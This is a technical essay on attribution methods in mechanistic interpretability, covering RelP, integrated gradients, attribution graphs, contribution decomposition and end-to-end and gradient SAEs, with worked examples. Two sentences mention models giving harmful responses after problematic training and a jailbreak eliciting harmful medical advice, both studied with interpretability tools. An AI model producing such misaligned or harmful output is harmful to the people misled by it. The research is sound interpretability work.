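The case for RelP is mainly empirical, because the method has two theoretical weaknesses. It misses units that act only by redirecting attention, as does the J-lens with fixed attention patterns. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also objects that layerwise relevance propagation can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, because its rules depend on how each network implements the function.

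### Joint causes and redundant causes

The methods give different attributions for y = h₁h₂ at (2, 3) with a baseline of zero, where y rises from 0 to 6. The gradient with respect to h₁ is h₂, or 3, so activation times gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 for h₁. For h₂ it gives 3 × 2 = 6. Setting either unit to zero also lowers y by 6. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path (2t, 3t) as t goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for h₁ rises from 0 to 3 along this path and averages 1.5, so h₁ gets an attribution of 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for h₂ averages 1, so h₂ gets 3 × 1 = 3.

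The second function is y = min(h₁ + h₂, 1), which rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1). The function is flat at (1, 1), so both gradients are zero there. Removing either unit alone doesn't change y, because the other keeps it at 1. Along the path (t, t), each gradient is 1 until t = 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so integrated gradients gives each unit 0.5.

| Method | y = h₁h₂ at (2, 3) | y = min(h₁ + h₂, 1) at (1, 1) |
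|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Removing one unit | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Adding one unit to the baseline | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Total change in y | 6 | 1 |

Removing units one at a time counts a joint cause twice and gives a redundant cause no credit. Integrated gradients gets both totals right, but its attributions don't show how the units work together. It would also give 0.5 and 0.5 for y = (h₁ + h₂)/2, where each unit adds half on its own.

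Patching in both directions separates these cases. According to Nanda, copying an activation into the contrasting run tests whether it is sufficient, while copying the contrasting activation into the original run tests whether the original one is necessary. Each unit is necessary but not sufficient in the product, and sufficient but not necessary in the minimum.

Methods that satisfy completeness can also divide the credit differently. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of min(h₁, h₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credits h₁ with the whole change of 1, because h₁ is smaller all along the path. The Shapley value, which averages each unit's contribution over every order of switching the units on, gives each unit 0.5. The paper calls a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

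Backups are harder still. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads copy the correct name to the output, and when a researcher ablates one of them, later heads change their behaviour to compensate, so the ablation understates the first head's contribution. If the baseline is zero, a backup that is inactive until something fails gets an attribution of zero from ablation, activation times gradient and integrated gradients. Mueller recommends ablating the causes already found and searching again, and also switching on inactive units. Backups are well documented in language models, but in 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several active units were each sufficient, as in the minimum.

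### How the method changed the case for neurons

The choice of method can change which parts of a network look important. Researchers often use attributions to find a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for a behaviour. Jafari and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that about 100 SAE latents accounted for most of Pythia 70M's ability to match verbs to subjects. It took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half of that ability. This difference seemed to show that neurons are the wrong units.

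Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue phrases such as "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". The explained output was the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one, and the baseline came from the same phrase with its subject switched between singular and plural. They scored units on 300 pairs for each of four sentence types and tested the resulting circuits on 40 more.

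Each circuit consisted of the k units with the highest attributions. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, Arora and colleagues set everything else to its average and checked how much of the logit difference remained, on a scale where the full model scores 1 and a fully ablated one scores 0. They then ablated only the circuit, which should bring the score close to 0 if the circuit is complete.

Arora and colleagues made two changes to the usual procedure. First, they used the activations inside the MLP layer, before the last matrix mixes them, whereas earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the layer's output as its neurons. The circuits became about 100 times smaller, which they suggest is because the nonlinearity makes the inner activations meaningful coordinates, unlike the outputs.

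The second change replaced integrated gradients with RelP. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, which closed the remaining gap with SAE latents. Neurons inside the layer also gave much smaller circuits than the layer's outputs did in two Gemma 2 models, and in Llama when the baseline was zero instead of a contrasting prompt.

Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs on this task therefore came from how researchers had measured the neurons. The sentences are short and come from templates, so the result doesn't show that neurons do as well on every behaviour. In a harder example, Arora and colleagues asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Without a contrasting prompt, they used a baseline of zero and explained the sum of the top five logits. They found 257 neurons with high attributions and picked out six groups, 23 neurons in all, whose descriptions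 fitted the steps of the reasoning. Rescaling a group's activations changed the top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group produced the capitals of other states.

RelP's advantage also depends on the size of the units. On a benchmark whose units are whole attention heads and MLP layers, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 for RelP on Llama 3.1, the same as for a version of ordinary attribution patching. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings on the same benchmark and found that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with the stronger ones about MLP layers, but not about attention heads. The paper's own method learns the ranking by training it to preserve the output, and has the best score on the benchmark, 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. A finding that rests on a single gradient method needs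 to be checked by patching, especially if it concerns MLP layers.

### Latents near the cutoff

Attributions can also connect units to one another. An attribution graph for SAE latents uses gradients to estimate how a latent in one layer affects the latents in the next. The method has a problem with TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents, because the graph includes only latents that the SAE has already selected.

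Suppose k = 1 and two latents in the later layer have scores of 1.00 and 0.98, so their codes are (1, 0). Ablating an earlier latent lowers the first score by 0.03. The second latent now has the higher score, so the codes become (0, 0.98). The graph predicts (0.97, 0), which misses almost the entire change.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that such switches are common. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, ablating one latent changed which latents were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. On one pair, the graph's median error in predicting the new codes was 0.739, where 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1. Adding the predicted change to every latent's score and then selecting again cut the error to 0.121. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075, because ReLU codes grow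 gradually from zero instead of jumping. Most of the failure therefore comes from the SAE's selection rule rather than the network.

The new selection predicted the codes better than the old one did, but it predicted the output worse. Li inserted the predicted codes into the model and estimated how each ablation would change the logit difference between two verb forms. The average error was 0.285 logits with the new selection, 0.146 with the old one, and 0.237 for a prediction of no change.

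The reason is that when one latent replaces another, the activations rebuilt from the codes jump further than the model's real activations. In the real model, the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct also changes and cancels the excess, but the test held that part fixed. On the evidence of one task and one pair of SAEs, selecting again helps to predict which latents will fire, but keeping the old selection is better for predicting the model's output.

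The cutoff also makes attribution graphs look less reproducible than they are. Li translated graphs between SAEs trained with different seeds by expressing each latent in one SAE as a combination of latents in the other. This recovered 85% of a graph, measured by its squared entries, but 47% when the second SAE's graph kept only its own selected latents. Restoring the 10% of its unselected latents that were closest to the cutoff reversed 73% of that drop.

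## Decomposing attributions to find what caused the outputs

The attributions for one input explain a single output. To find causes that recur, a researcher can compute attributions for many inputs, stack them into a table and fit a dictionary to it. Each direction in the dictionary is a group of units that tend to affect the output together.

### Credit in a video game

In 2020, researchers tried this on a network that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. From each image of the game, the network chooses an action and computes a value, which estimates the chance of reaching the coin, discounted for time. The researchers chose this value as the output to explain.

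The researchers applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to two tables. The first held the activations of a 32-channel layer, with one row for each position in each of a few thousand images. The second held integrated gradients for the same layer, with a baseline of zero. Because NMF requires non-negative values, they put the positive and negative parts of the attributions in separate rows.

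Four directions fitted to the attributions picked out buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and characters moving right. The first four directions fitted to the activations mostly picked out walls and platforms. The comparison is loose, because the activation dictionary had 16 directions and NMF doesn't rank them by importance. Some of its later directions also picked out coins and buzzsaws.

The researchers then tested the attribution directions by editing the network. For a direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², which removes any activity along v before that layer can use it. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

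| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The buzzsaw edit was specific but incomplete. Buzzsaws caused failures on 32.20% of levels when the researchers made them invisible to the original network, so the edited network must still have had some way to detect them. Each direction also lay almost entirely along one channel, so the edit came close to deleting a single channel. The test is good evidence that attributions can find a channel that matters, but weak evidence that a decomposition can find a group of channels that work together.

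### From 50,000 photographs to contribution modes

Melander and colleagues developed a fuller version of the idea, called contribution decomposition, or CODEC. Their main experiment used ResNet-50 and the 50,000 validation photographs from ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 classes.

For each photograph, they used integrated gradients to compute how much each channel at each position contributed to the top logit. They then added up each channel's attributions over all positions. This sum is meaningful because integrated gradients satisfies completeness.

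Next, they set the negative sums to zero. A channel that adds 3 to the logit in one part of the photograph and subtracts 2 in another gets an entry of 1 in the table, while a channel that adds 2 and subtracts 3 gets 0. The finished table for a layer has one row per photograph and one column per channel.

The autoencoder fitted to this table is a slightly modified SAE. Its encoder squeezes each code into the range 0 to 1, then sets codes below 0.9 to zero. Each direction, which Melander and colleagues call a mode, is therefore either off or almost fully on. The dictionary has three times as many modes as the layer has channels, and its entries can't be negative.

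To find out what a mode does, the researchers correlated its codes with each of the 1,000 classes. They also traced its effect back to the pixels by following the gradient from the output to the image through only the mode's main channels. This tracing is needed because a table of attributions doesn't record what triggered the units. For two modes associated with violins, it highlighted details such as shiny wood and hands, and the same kinds of detail in photographs from other classes.

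### The comparison with activations

Melander and colleagues fitted the same kind of autoencoder to the activations of the same layers. The autoencoders reconstructed contributions and activations almost equally well, with an average R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.85 and 0.84. The two tables differed more in their structure and in how well their modes could control the network.

| Measure on ResNet-50 | Result |
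|---|---|
| Sparsity across channels | Higher for contributions at every layer |
| PCA components needed for 95% of the variance in class averages | More for contributions |
| Correlation between modes and classes | Higher for contributions, especially in intermediate layers |
| Removing or keeping a mode's main channels | Contribution modes controlled the target class with fewer channels |

They measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all channels have equal values and 1 when only one channel is nonzero. Contributions became sparser with depth. They were sparser than activations partly by definition, since every inactive channel and some active ones contribute nothing. But the class averages also needed more dimensions, so the network was not just using the same few channels for every class.

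In early layers, channels with large positive effects on the top logit also tended to have large negative effects elsewhere in the image. This correlation weakened in later layers. The change isn't visible in ReLU activations because they are never negative.

For the control tests, Melander and colleagues found the mode most correlated with a class and ranked the channels by their weight in that mode. In the ablation test they removed the top channels, and in the preservation test they kept only those. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most correlated with the black widow spider class, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 classes, contribution modes were more reliable than activation modes for choosing which channels to remove or keep.

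Melander and colleagues also applied the method to a broader category by adding together all the modes that had a correlation above 0.2 with photographs of dogs. Removing the combined mode's main channels from layers 12–15 eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs, with little effect on other classes.

### How much the class tests favour contributions

These tests suit a table built from effects on the top logit. Suppose the last layer has three channels, the panda logit is 3h₁ and the violin logit is 3h₂:

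| Photograph | Activations | Top logit | Contributions to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | (2, 1, 3) | Panda, 6 | (6, 0, 0) |
| Violin | (1, 2, 3) | Violin, 6 | (0, 6, 0) |

The two activation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.93, while the contribution vectors are perpendicular. Contributions separate the classes so well because the explained output changes between rows. The first row uses the panda weights and the second uses the violin weights. The autoencoder never saw the class labels, as Melander and colleagues point out, but the network's predicted class determined which logit each row explained.

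This helps someone who wants to control the classification, but it also means that the higher correlation with classes is weak evidence that contributions are better for discovering structure in general.

The preservation test also can't distinguish a network that has kept a working black widow detector from a damaged one that answers "black widow" to everything. It measures accuracy on photographs of the target class and of other classes, and both networks would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second. The ablation results are more convincing because the network has to keep recognising the other classes.

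It is also unclear how much the dictionary adds to the attributions. A simpler method would average the contributions over photographs of a class and rank the channels by that average. For pandas, this average had a correlation of 0.6 with the best mode. The control tests compared contribution modes with activation modes, so they don't show whether contribution modes would beat the simpler method.

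The results changed little with the random seed, and they seem more stable than those of SAEs fitted to activations. But Melander and colleagues added up all the modes associated with each class before comparing seeds, so two dictionaries could divide a class's channels among their modes quite differently and still agree on the total.

### Vision transformers and the retina

The results on ViT-B, an image transformer, partly address the objection about class tests. Activation modes were more correlated with classes than contribution modes were, but contribution modes worked better for choosing channels to ablate. In the deeper half of the residual stream, removing the channels chosen using activation modes hurt other classes more than the target class. Melander and colleagues suggest that some channels represent a class while acting against it.

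This is the clearest evidence in the study that a good detector can be a poor guide to what caused the outputs. It also shows that a table of attributions is less useful than the activations for finding out whether a layer represents a class.

Control was weaker in ViT-B than in ResNet-50. Removing an MLP or attention layer reduced performance by only about 10%, because the residual stream carries information past it. The tests were also small, with six trials per layer, each covering ten target classes and ten photographs per class. Melander and colleagues summed the contributions over all image patches, as they had over positions in ResNet-50, but doubt that this is the best choice for a transformer.

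CODEC was also applied to a small network that predicts how ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, respond to natural scenes. This network had no top logit, so contributions were computed for surprisal, −log₂ P(x), which is large when the cells' joint response x is unusual. A positive contribution therefore made the response more unexpected.

The modes from the network's first two layers sorted the ganglion cells into nearly the same three groups. The receptive field of a single cell also varied with the combination of active modes, from a centre with an opposing surround to oriented patterns. Earlier work had found that units in this kind of network closely match recordings from real retinal interneurons, so the modes suggest which interneurons might work together, a hypothesis that experiments on living tissue could test. The results also show that the explained output doesn't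 have to be a class.

### Why language models rarely get this treatment

Melander and colleagues left it to future work to fit a dictionary to a language model's attributions. One difficulty is choosing which outputs to explain, since each needs its own table. An image classifier makes one prediction per photograph, but a language model makes one at every token, and it could continue most passages in many ways.

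Explaining one fixed continuation can hide this variety. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) instead samples many continuations and clusters them by both their meaning and their attributions to the prompt. This finds groups that clustering by either one alone misses.

The amount of computation attributions require depends heavily on the number of outputs. Melander and colleagues timed attributions for Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, on a set of older GPUs. For a 4,096-token passage, they projected about 1 second with a version of activation times gradient and 11 seconds with integrated gradients. At those speeds, collecting 4 billion rows, as many as the smaller of the first Gemma Scope dictionaries used, would take 11 days with the first method and about four months with the second.

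That estimate assumes only one explained output per passage, so most rows would describe tokens far from the prediction being explained. Running a separate backward pass for each token's prediction would multiply the time by 4,096, and even the faster method would take more than a century on the same machines. Newer hardware would help, but not enough to make this routine. Summing all the predictions would need only one pass, but a row would then no longer explain any particular prediction.

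Another shortcut, attributing each prediction only to activations at the same token, can miss the neuron that contributed most to the prediction. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, this neuron was on an earlier token more than half the time.

Positive and negative attributions can also cancel when a researcher adds them over tokens, and keeping only the positive ones hides whatever lowered the output. The CoinRun researchers described how a feature's attribution could change sign without changing the network's predictions. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points at the end of a level, where a coin and a long wall always appear together. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The wall's attribution would be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

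Another approach is to train the dictionaries so that each latent affects only a few later ones. This takes a lot of compute, because two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each have about a billion possible connections between them. One attempt on Pythia 70M learned which connections to keep during training, but reconstruction was poor and many latents never fired. Ordinary dictionaries trained in the same way also had many such latents, so the sparse connections were probably only part of the problem. Another researcher tried to penalise the attributions between latents directly, but gave up because the method took too much compute and was hard to get working.

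Researchers have tried related approaches for attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, mention SAEs trained so that only a few pairs of latents determine where a model attends. Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they tried to replace an attention layer with a wider one made of simpler heads. They ran into training difficulties they could not resolve, but still thought the approach could probably work. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead trains the model under study further, so that it uses sparser attention while maintaining its performance.

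The evidence that sparse attribution objectives are brittle comes from a few informal reports, mostly on small models or closely related methods. It explains why few people use these objectives, but it doesn't show that they can't work.

### Attribution graphs explain one prompt

Most work on language models fits the dictionary first and computes attributions afterwards. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder as its dictionary. This relative of the SAE reads the residual stream and uses a few active latents to predict the outputs of the MLP layers, so it is fitted to activations. Researchers compute attributions only later, when they pick a prompt and graph how the latents affected one another and the output.

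Each connection in the graph has a strength of

activation of the earlier latent × its linear effect on the later latent

The effect is linear because the method holds the attention patterns and normalisation fixed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the method removes those with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the latents and reduces the explained behaviour by only 20%.

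For example, an 18-layer language model completed the acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through latents for their first letters to the output. A table of attributions to the final logit would show how much each latent mattered, but not the order in which the latents acted.

A graph doesn't show which of its steps recur on other prompts. *Circuit Tracing* used twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. The paper usually deals with this by grouping similar latents by hand. The transcoder also has weights that stay the same across prompts. These helped to explain how the model adds small numbers, but were mostly hard to interpret.

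Holding attention patterns fixed can also leave out the most interesting step. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", the original graph shows that the model copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, but not why it attended to that name. To explain the attention, Kamath and colleagues split each attention score into products of latents at the two tokens. They found that latents for the name of an aunt or uncle helped direct attention to "Sally". When they removed these latents from the relevant attention calculation, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. Their method uses SAEs on the residual stream, which makes the attributions through MLP layers nonlinear and possibly specific to the prompt.

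Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, also compute attributions for the latents of an existing dictionary. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, they use these attributions to study why a model gives harmful responses. Their earlier method started with the latents whose activations changed most after problematic training.

### Grouping credit across prompts

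The simplest way to combine attributions from many prompts is to average them, but the average can suggest a cause that never occurred. In the four-unit network from earlier, the attributions were (0, 5, 0, 0) on two inputs and (0, 0, 5, 0) on the other two. Their average is (0, 2.5, 2.5, 0), which suggests that units 2 and 3 work together, although only one of them had a nonzero attribution on each input.

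Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that this happens in real models. They mixed two tasks in equal proportions, addition and remembering which object was in which box, and averaged each connection's attribution in Llama 3.1 8B over the mixture. They then kept the top 5% of connections as a circuit and measured its faithfulness, where a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

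| Circuit found from | Score on addition | Score on objects in boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects in boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit mostly combines connections from the two separate circuits, so its high score on both tasks doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for them. The same problem can arise within a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three people, and found that each variant's circuit also worked on the other in only 43 pairs.

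To address this, they cluster the examples by attribution before averaging, then find a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses and test whether the resulting circuits behave differently. Clustering is simpler than fitting a dictionary, but it assigns each example to one group, while a dictionary can describe an example as a combination of several causes.

Arora and colleagues group neurons instead of examples. For each neuron on each prompt, they record which input tokens drove it and how much it contributed to each of the top five logits. They group two neurons together only if both records are similar, because neurons that respond to the same words often push the output in opposite directions. When k-means, a standard clustering method, sorted the neurons into 16 clusters, 14.4% of neuron pairs within clusters had opposite effects on every output. With Arora and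 colleagues' method, 0.1% did. They also found groups of neurons they could adjust to influence a jailbreak that makes the model give harmful medical advice.

### Silent units and steep gradients

Both attribution graphs and CODEC have trouble with units that matter because they are inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that promote "can't answer" responses, and latents for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why the "can't answer" latents are inactive, but a standard attribution graph includes only active latents. *Circuit Tracing* suggests comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and including any latent that is active on either.

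Li's experiments on TopK SAEs suggest that silent latents can account for much of the change after an intervention. When ablating one latent changed which latents the next SAE selected, the latents that switched on or off accounted on average for 73–84% of the squared change in the codes. Those that switched on accounted for 33–39%, and the original graph would have omitted all of them.

Attributions also miss units that don't affect the chosen output. If a channel helps an image classifier choose "panda" only by lowering the logit for "bear", it contributes nothing to the panda logit. Explaining the difference between the top two logits would reveal it. Melander and colleagues tried this output on four layers and reconstructed the contributions with an R² above 0.85, but their main comparison with activations used the top logit.

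Attributions combine activations with gradients, so directions learned from them are risky to use for editing activations. Suppose y = 10h₁ + h₂ and the activations are (0.5, 5). Each unit has an attribution of 5, so a dictionary might learn the direction (1, 1). Removing this direction from the activations, as in the CoinRun edit, leaves (−2.25, 2.25) and changes y from 10 to −20.25. Setting both units to zero instead reduces y to 0, which is consistent with the attributions. CODEC avoids the problem by using its modes only to choose which channels to remove or keep.

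## Reconstructing activations while protecting the output

Another option is to keep reconstructing activations but give more weight to errors that change the network's output more.

### The cost of a small error

Suppose a dictionary rebuilds a layer's activations h with an error e, so that later layers receive h + e. Each logit then changes by some amount dᵢ, and the model's probabilities change from p to q. For a model that computes its probabilities with a softmax, the KL divergence between the two has an exact form:

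KL(p‖q) = log(Σ pᵢ exp(dᵢ)) − Σ pᵢdᵢ

When the changes are small, the first term is approximately the average of the dᵢ plus half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability. The second term subtracts the average, which leaves half the variance. For a small error, d ≈ Je, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activations. Writing the variance as a matrix product gives

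KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe, where F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The network's own curvature doesn't appear in F because the divergence is at its minimum when there is no error, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains. F is a Fisher matrix like the one in NPEFF, but with a row and column for each activation instead of each weight.

An ordinary SAE in effect replaces F with the identity matrix, so errors of the same size cost the same in every direction. The difference can be large:

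| Error along one direction | Squared error | ½ eᵀFe |
|---|---|---|
| 1, where F is 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1, where F is 400 | 0.01 | 2 |

The squared error is 100 times larger for the first error, although that error has no effect on the output. F is zero along a direction if moving along it leaves the probabilities unchanged, either because no logits change or because they all change by the same amount.

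*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves with two-dimensional examples that reconstructions with the same squared error and sparsity can preserve different information. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) on one input and (0, 1) on another. One SAE returns (0.8, 0) and (0, 1), while another returns (1, 0) and (0, 0.8). Both use one latent per input and have the same total error, but only the second preserves a later computation that reads just the first unit.

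The formula estimates the divergence reliably only for small changes. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and moving one unit along some direction raises one logit by 20 and lowers the other by 20. F is then 400. For an error of 0.01, the formula gives 0.02 and the true divergence is 0.0199. For an error of 0.1, the formula gives 2 but the true divergence is only 1.33. The formula can also be too low. If an error adds 4 to the logit of a token with a probability of 1%, the formula gives 0.08 but the true divergence is 0.39. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) also says that neither the estimate nor the true divergence is an upper bound on the other.

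In real models, an error's effect on the loss depends heavily on its direction. Olmo and colleagues added random vectors to MLP outputs and found that a vector's length only weakly predicted how much the loss changed. The effect could vary by a factor of 1,000 depending on the vector's direction.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested the formula on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They moved activations along 64 random directions by distances from 0.3 to 128, and the predicted divergence closely tracked the observed one. They also estimated how many directions the output is sensitive to, using (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of F. This estimate equals the number of dimensions if all the eigenvalues are equal, and 1 if only one is above zero. The median for each model was between 23 and 47, about 1% of the residual stream's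 dimensions.

A dictionary can't simply drop the other 99%, because F and the sensitive directions change with the input. Some of that 99% may also be useful for monitoring. Shafran and Geva trained linear probes, which detect a concept from its direction in the activations, and restricted them to the 128 directions with the largest average effect on the output. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median steering score rose by between 17% and 118% over ordinary probes, depending on the model. However, the restricted probes often did no better than a difference in means, which is much simpler to compute.

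### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

F requires a Jacobian for every input, but training can instead measure the change in the output directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, insert an SAE's reconstruction into the network and run the remaining layers. They then adjust the SAE to minimise

KL divergence between the original and new outputs + λ Σ |zᵢ|

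The network's weights stay fixed. The SAE still takes activations as its input, but its output no longer has to resemble them. Because the objective uses the true divergence, it also works for errors too large for the quadratic formula.

However, different computations can produce the same output. In the four-unit network, input A has activations (8, 0.5, 0, 4), and unit 2 supplies 5 of the output of 6. If an SAE reconstructed these activations as (0, 0, 1, 4), unit 3 would supply the 5 instead. The output would still be 6, so the reconstruction would count as perfect under this objective.

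Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a second version, which adds the squared reconstruction error at every later layer to the loss. In a deeper network, replacing unit 2 with unit 3 would probably change some activations in later layers, and this version would penalise those changes. It doesn't penalise errors at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can still leave out a unit that no later layer uses, such as unit 1.

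They tested both versions on GPT-2 small and on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. For GPT-2 small, each dictionary started with 46,080 directions for a residual stream of 768 dimensions. These three SAEs, from layer 6, do similar damage to the model's predictions:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Latents in use overall | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
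| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

GPT-2 small's loss was 3.139. The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents as the SAE trained end to end to preserve the predictions equally well. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the extra computation doesn't explain its advantage, because giving the ordinary SAE twice as much data or a larger dictionary didn't noticeably improve it.

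Some advantage was to be expected, because the end-to-end SAEs were optimising nearly the same quantity that the comparison used. In automated interpretability tests, latents from the version with later layers still scored at least as well as those from ordinary SAEs.

The concern about different computations was justified. The purely end-to-end SAE reproduced the activations of later layers much less accurately than the ordinary SAE, and it learned quite different directions when trained with a different seed. The version also trained to reconstruct later layers' activations largely fixed both problems. It is the better choice for studying how a network reaches its output.

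Later work raised doubts about how much the individual latents matter. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) moved activations along the directions of latents that were inactive on the passage and measured the change in the output. When each SAE had about 30 active latents per token, the purely end-to-end directions changed the output least. Directions from the version with later layers had less effect than ordinary SAE directions for short moves, but the gap narrowed for longer moves.

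Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end directions are spread too evenly across activation space. GPT-2 responds less to evenly spread random directions than to random directions that vary in the same pattern as real activations. They also caution that comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with that number. In any case, end-to-end training rewards latents for reproducing the output together, and doesn't require each one to have a large effect when added to an unrelated passage.

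They also lengthened the SAEs' reconstruction errors to see when the output would start to change. For end-to-end SAEs, the output changed little until the error reached a length of about 50 (two real activation vectors are typically about 82 apart), then changed sharply. End-to-end training had therefore produced errors in directions where moderate errors barely affect the output but larger ones do.

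Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction error alone until the last 25 million tokens, then added the divergence to the objective. The divergence was rescaled on every batch so that both terms counted equally. This removed 20–50% of the extra loss caused by the SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, the method matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels and took about half as long. It did worse at the sparsest level, with 20 active latents.

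A very small, rank-2 correction to the finished SAE captured more than half of the benefit. This suggests that ordinary SAEs can preserve the output much better without an entirely new dictionary. The short extra stage had mixed effects on other tests. For ReLU SAEs, single latents became better at identifying concepts, and edits to one attribute had fewer side effects, but removing latents became less effective at stopping a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. Lower loss alone therefore doesn't show that the latents are more useful.

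### Gradient SAEs

Gradient SAEs change which latents the SAE selects but keep ordinary reconstruction error as the objective. A standard TopK SAE keeps the latents with the k largest codes. Olmo and colleagues instead keep those with the k largest values of

zᵢ × (1 + β|dᵢ·g|)

where zᵢ is the latent's code, dᵢ is its direction and g is the gradient of the model's next-token loss. The product zᵢ|dᵢ·g| is the size of the latent's attribution to the loss, measured from a baseline of zero. The parameter β sets how much that attribution counts, and the main experiments used 100,000.

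Suppose the SAE can keep only one of two latents:

| Latent | Code | Size of dᵢ·g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.00001 | 10 |
| Second | 1 | 0.0002 | 21 |

A standard SAE would keep the first latent, but the gradient SAE keeps the second, with its code still equal to 1. Training updates only the selected latents, so the dictionary learns to rebuild activations from directions that affect the loss. Olmo and colleagues preferred this to putting gradients in the objective, which they found unstable and computationally demanding.

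F is the average of ggᵀ over every possible next token, weighted by the model's probabilities. A gradient SAE uses only the g for the token that actually came next, which takes little compute but is noisy. Using g also makes the SAE less convenient, because encoding an activation requires a backward pass and knowing the next token.

On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as accurately as TopK SAEs and preserved the model's predictions slightly better. With 32 active latents, 34% of the gradient SAEs' latents were inactive for at least five consecutive batches, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end SAEs.

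The steering results were stronger. Olmo and colleagues used the unembedding to find the tokens each latent's direction pointed towards, then added that direction to the activations. On average, those tokens gained more than five times as much probability with gradient SAEs as with TopK SAEs, and other tokens gained less. The most powerful latents had similar effects in both, so most of the difference came from gradient SAEs having fewer latents that did almost nothing. However, the SAEs were trained on only about 14 million tokens. The test also suits latents that promote particular tokens directly, so a latent that affects the output only through several later steps might score poorly.

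Shafran and Geva's later results support choosing latents separately for each input. For a given concept, they calculated the direction that would most increase the probability of words related to it, separately in different passages. In most of the models they tested, these directions had a cosine similarity below 0.2. This variation also limits steering with one fixed direction, which can promote a concept in one passage and suppress it in another.

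### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq and colleagues protect the next layer's features instead of the final output. They remove directions with almost no variance, rescale the rest, and then use the right singular vectors of the Jacobian between the two layers as new axes. This ranks directions by their effect on all the next layer's features, just as PCA on gradients ranks them by their effect on a single output.

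Suppose a layer has coordinates a and b, and the next layer has two features:

f₁ = 3a + 3b and f₂ = a − b

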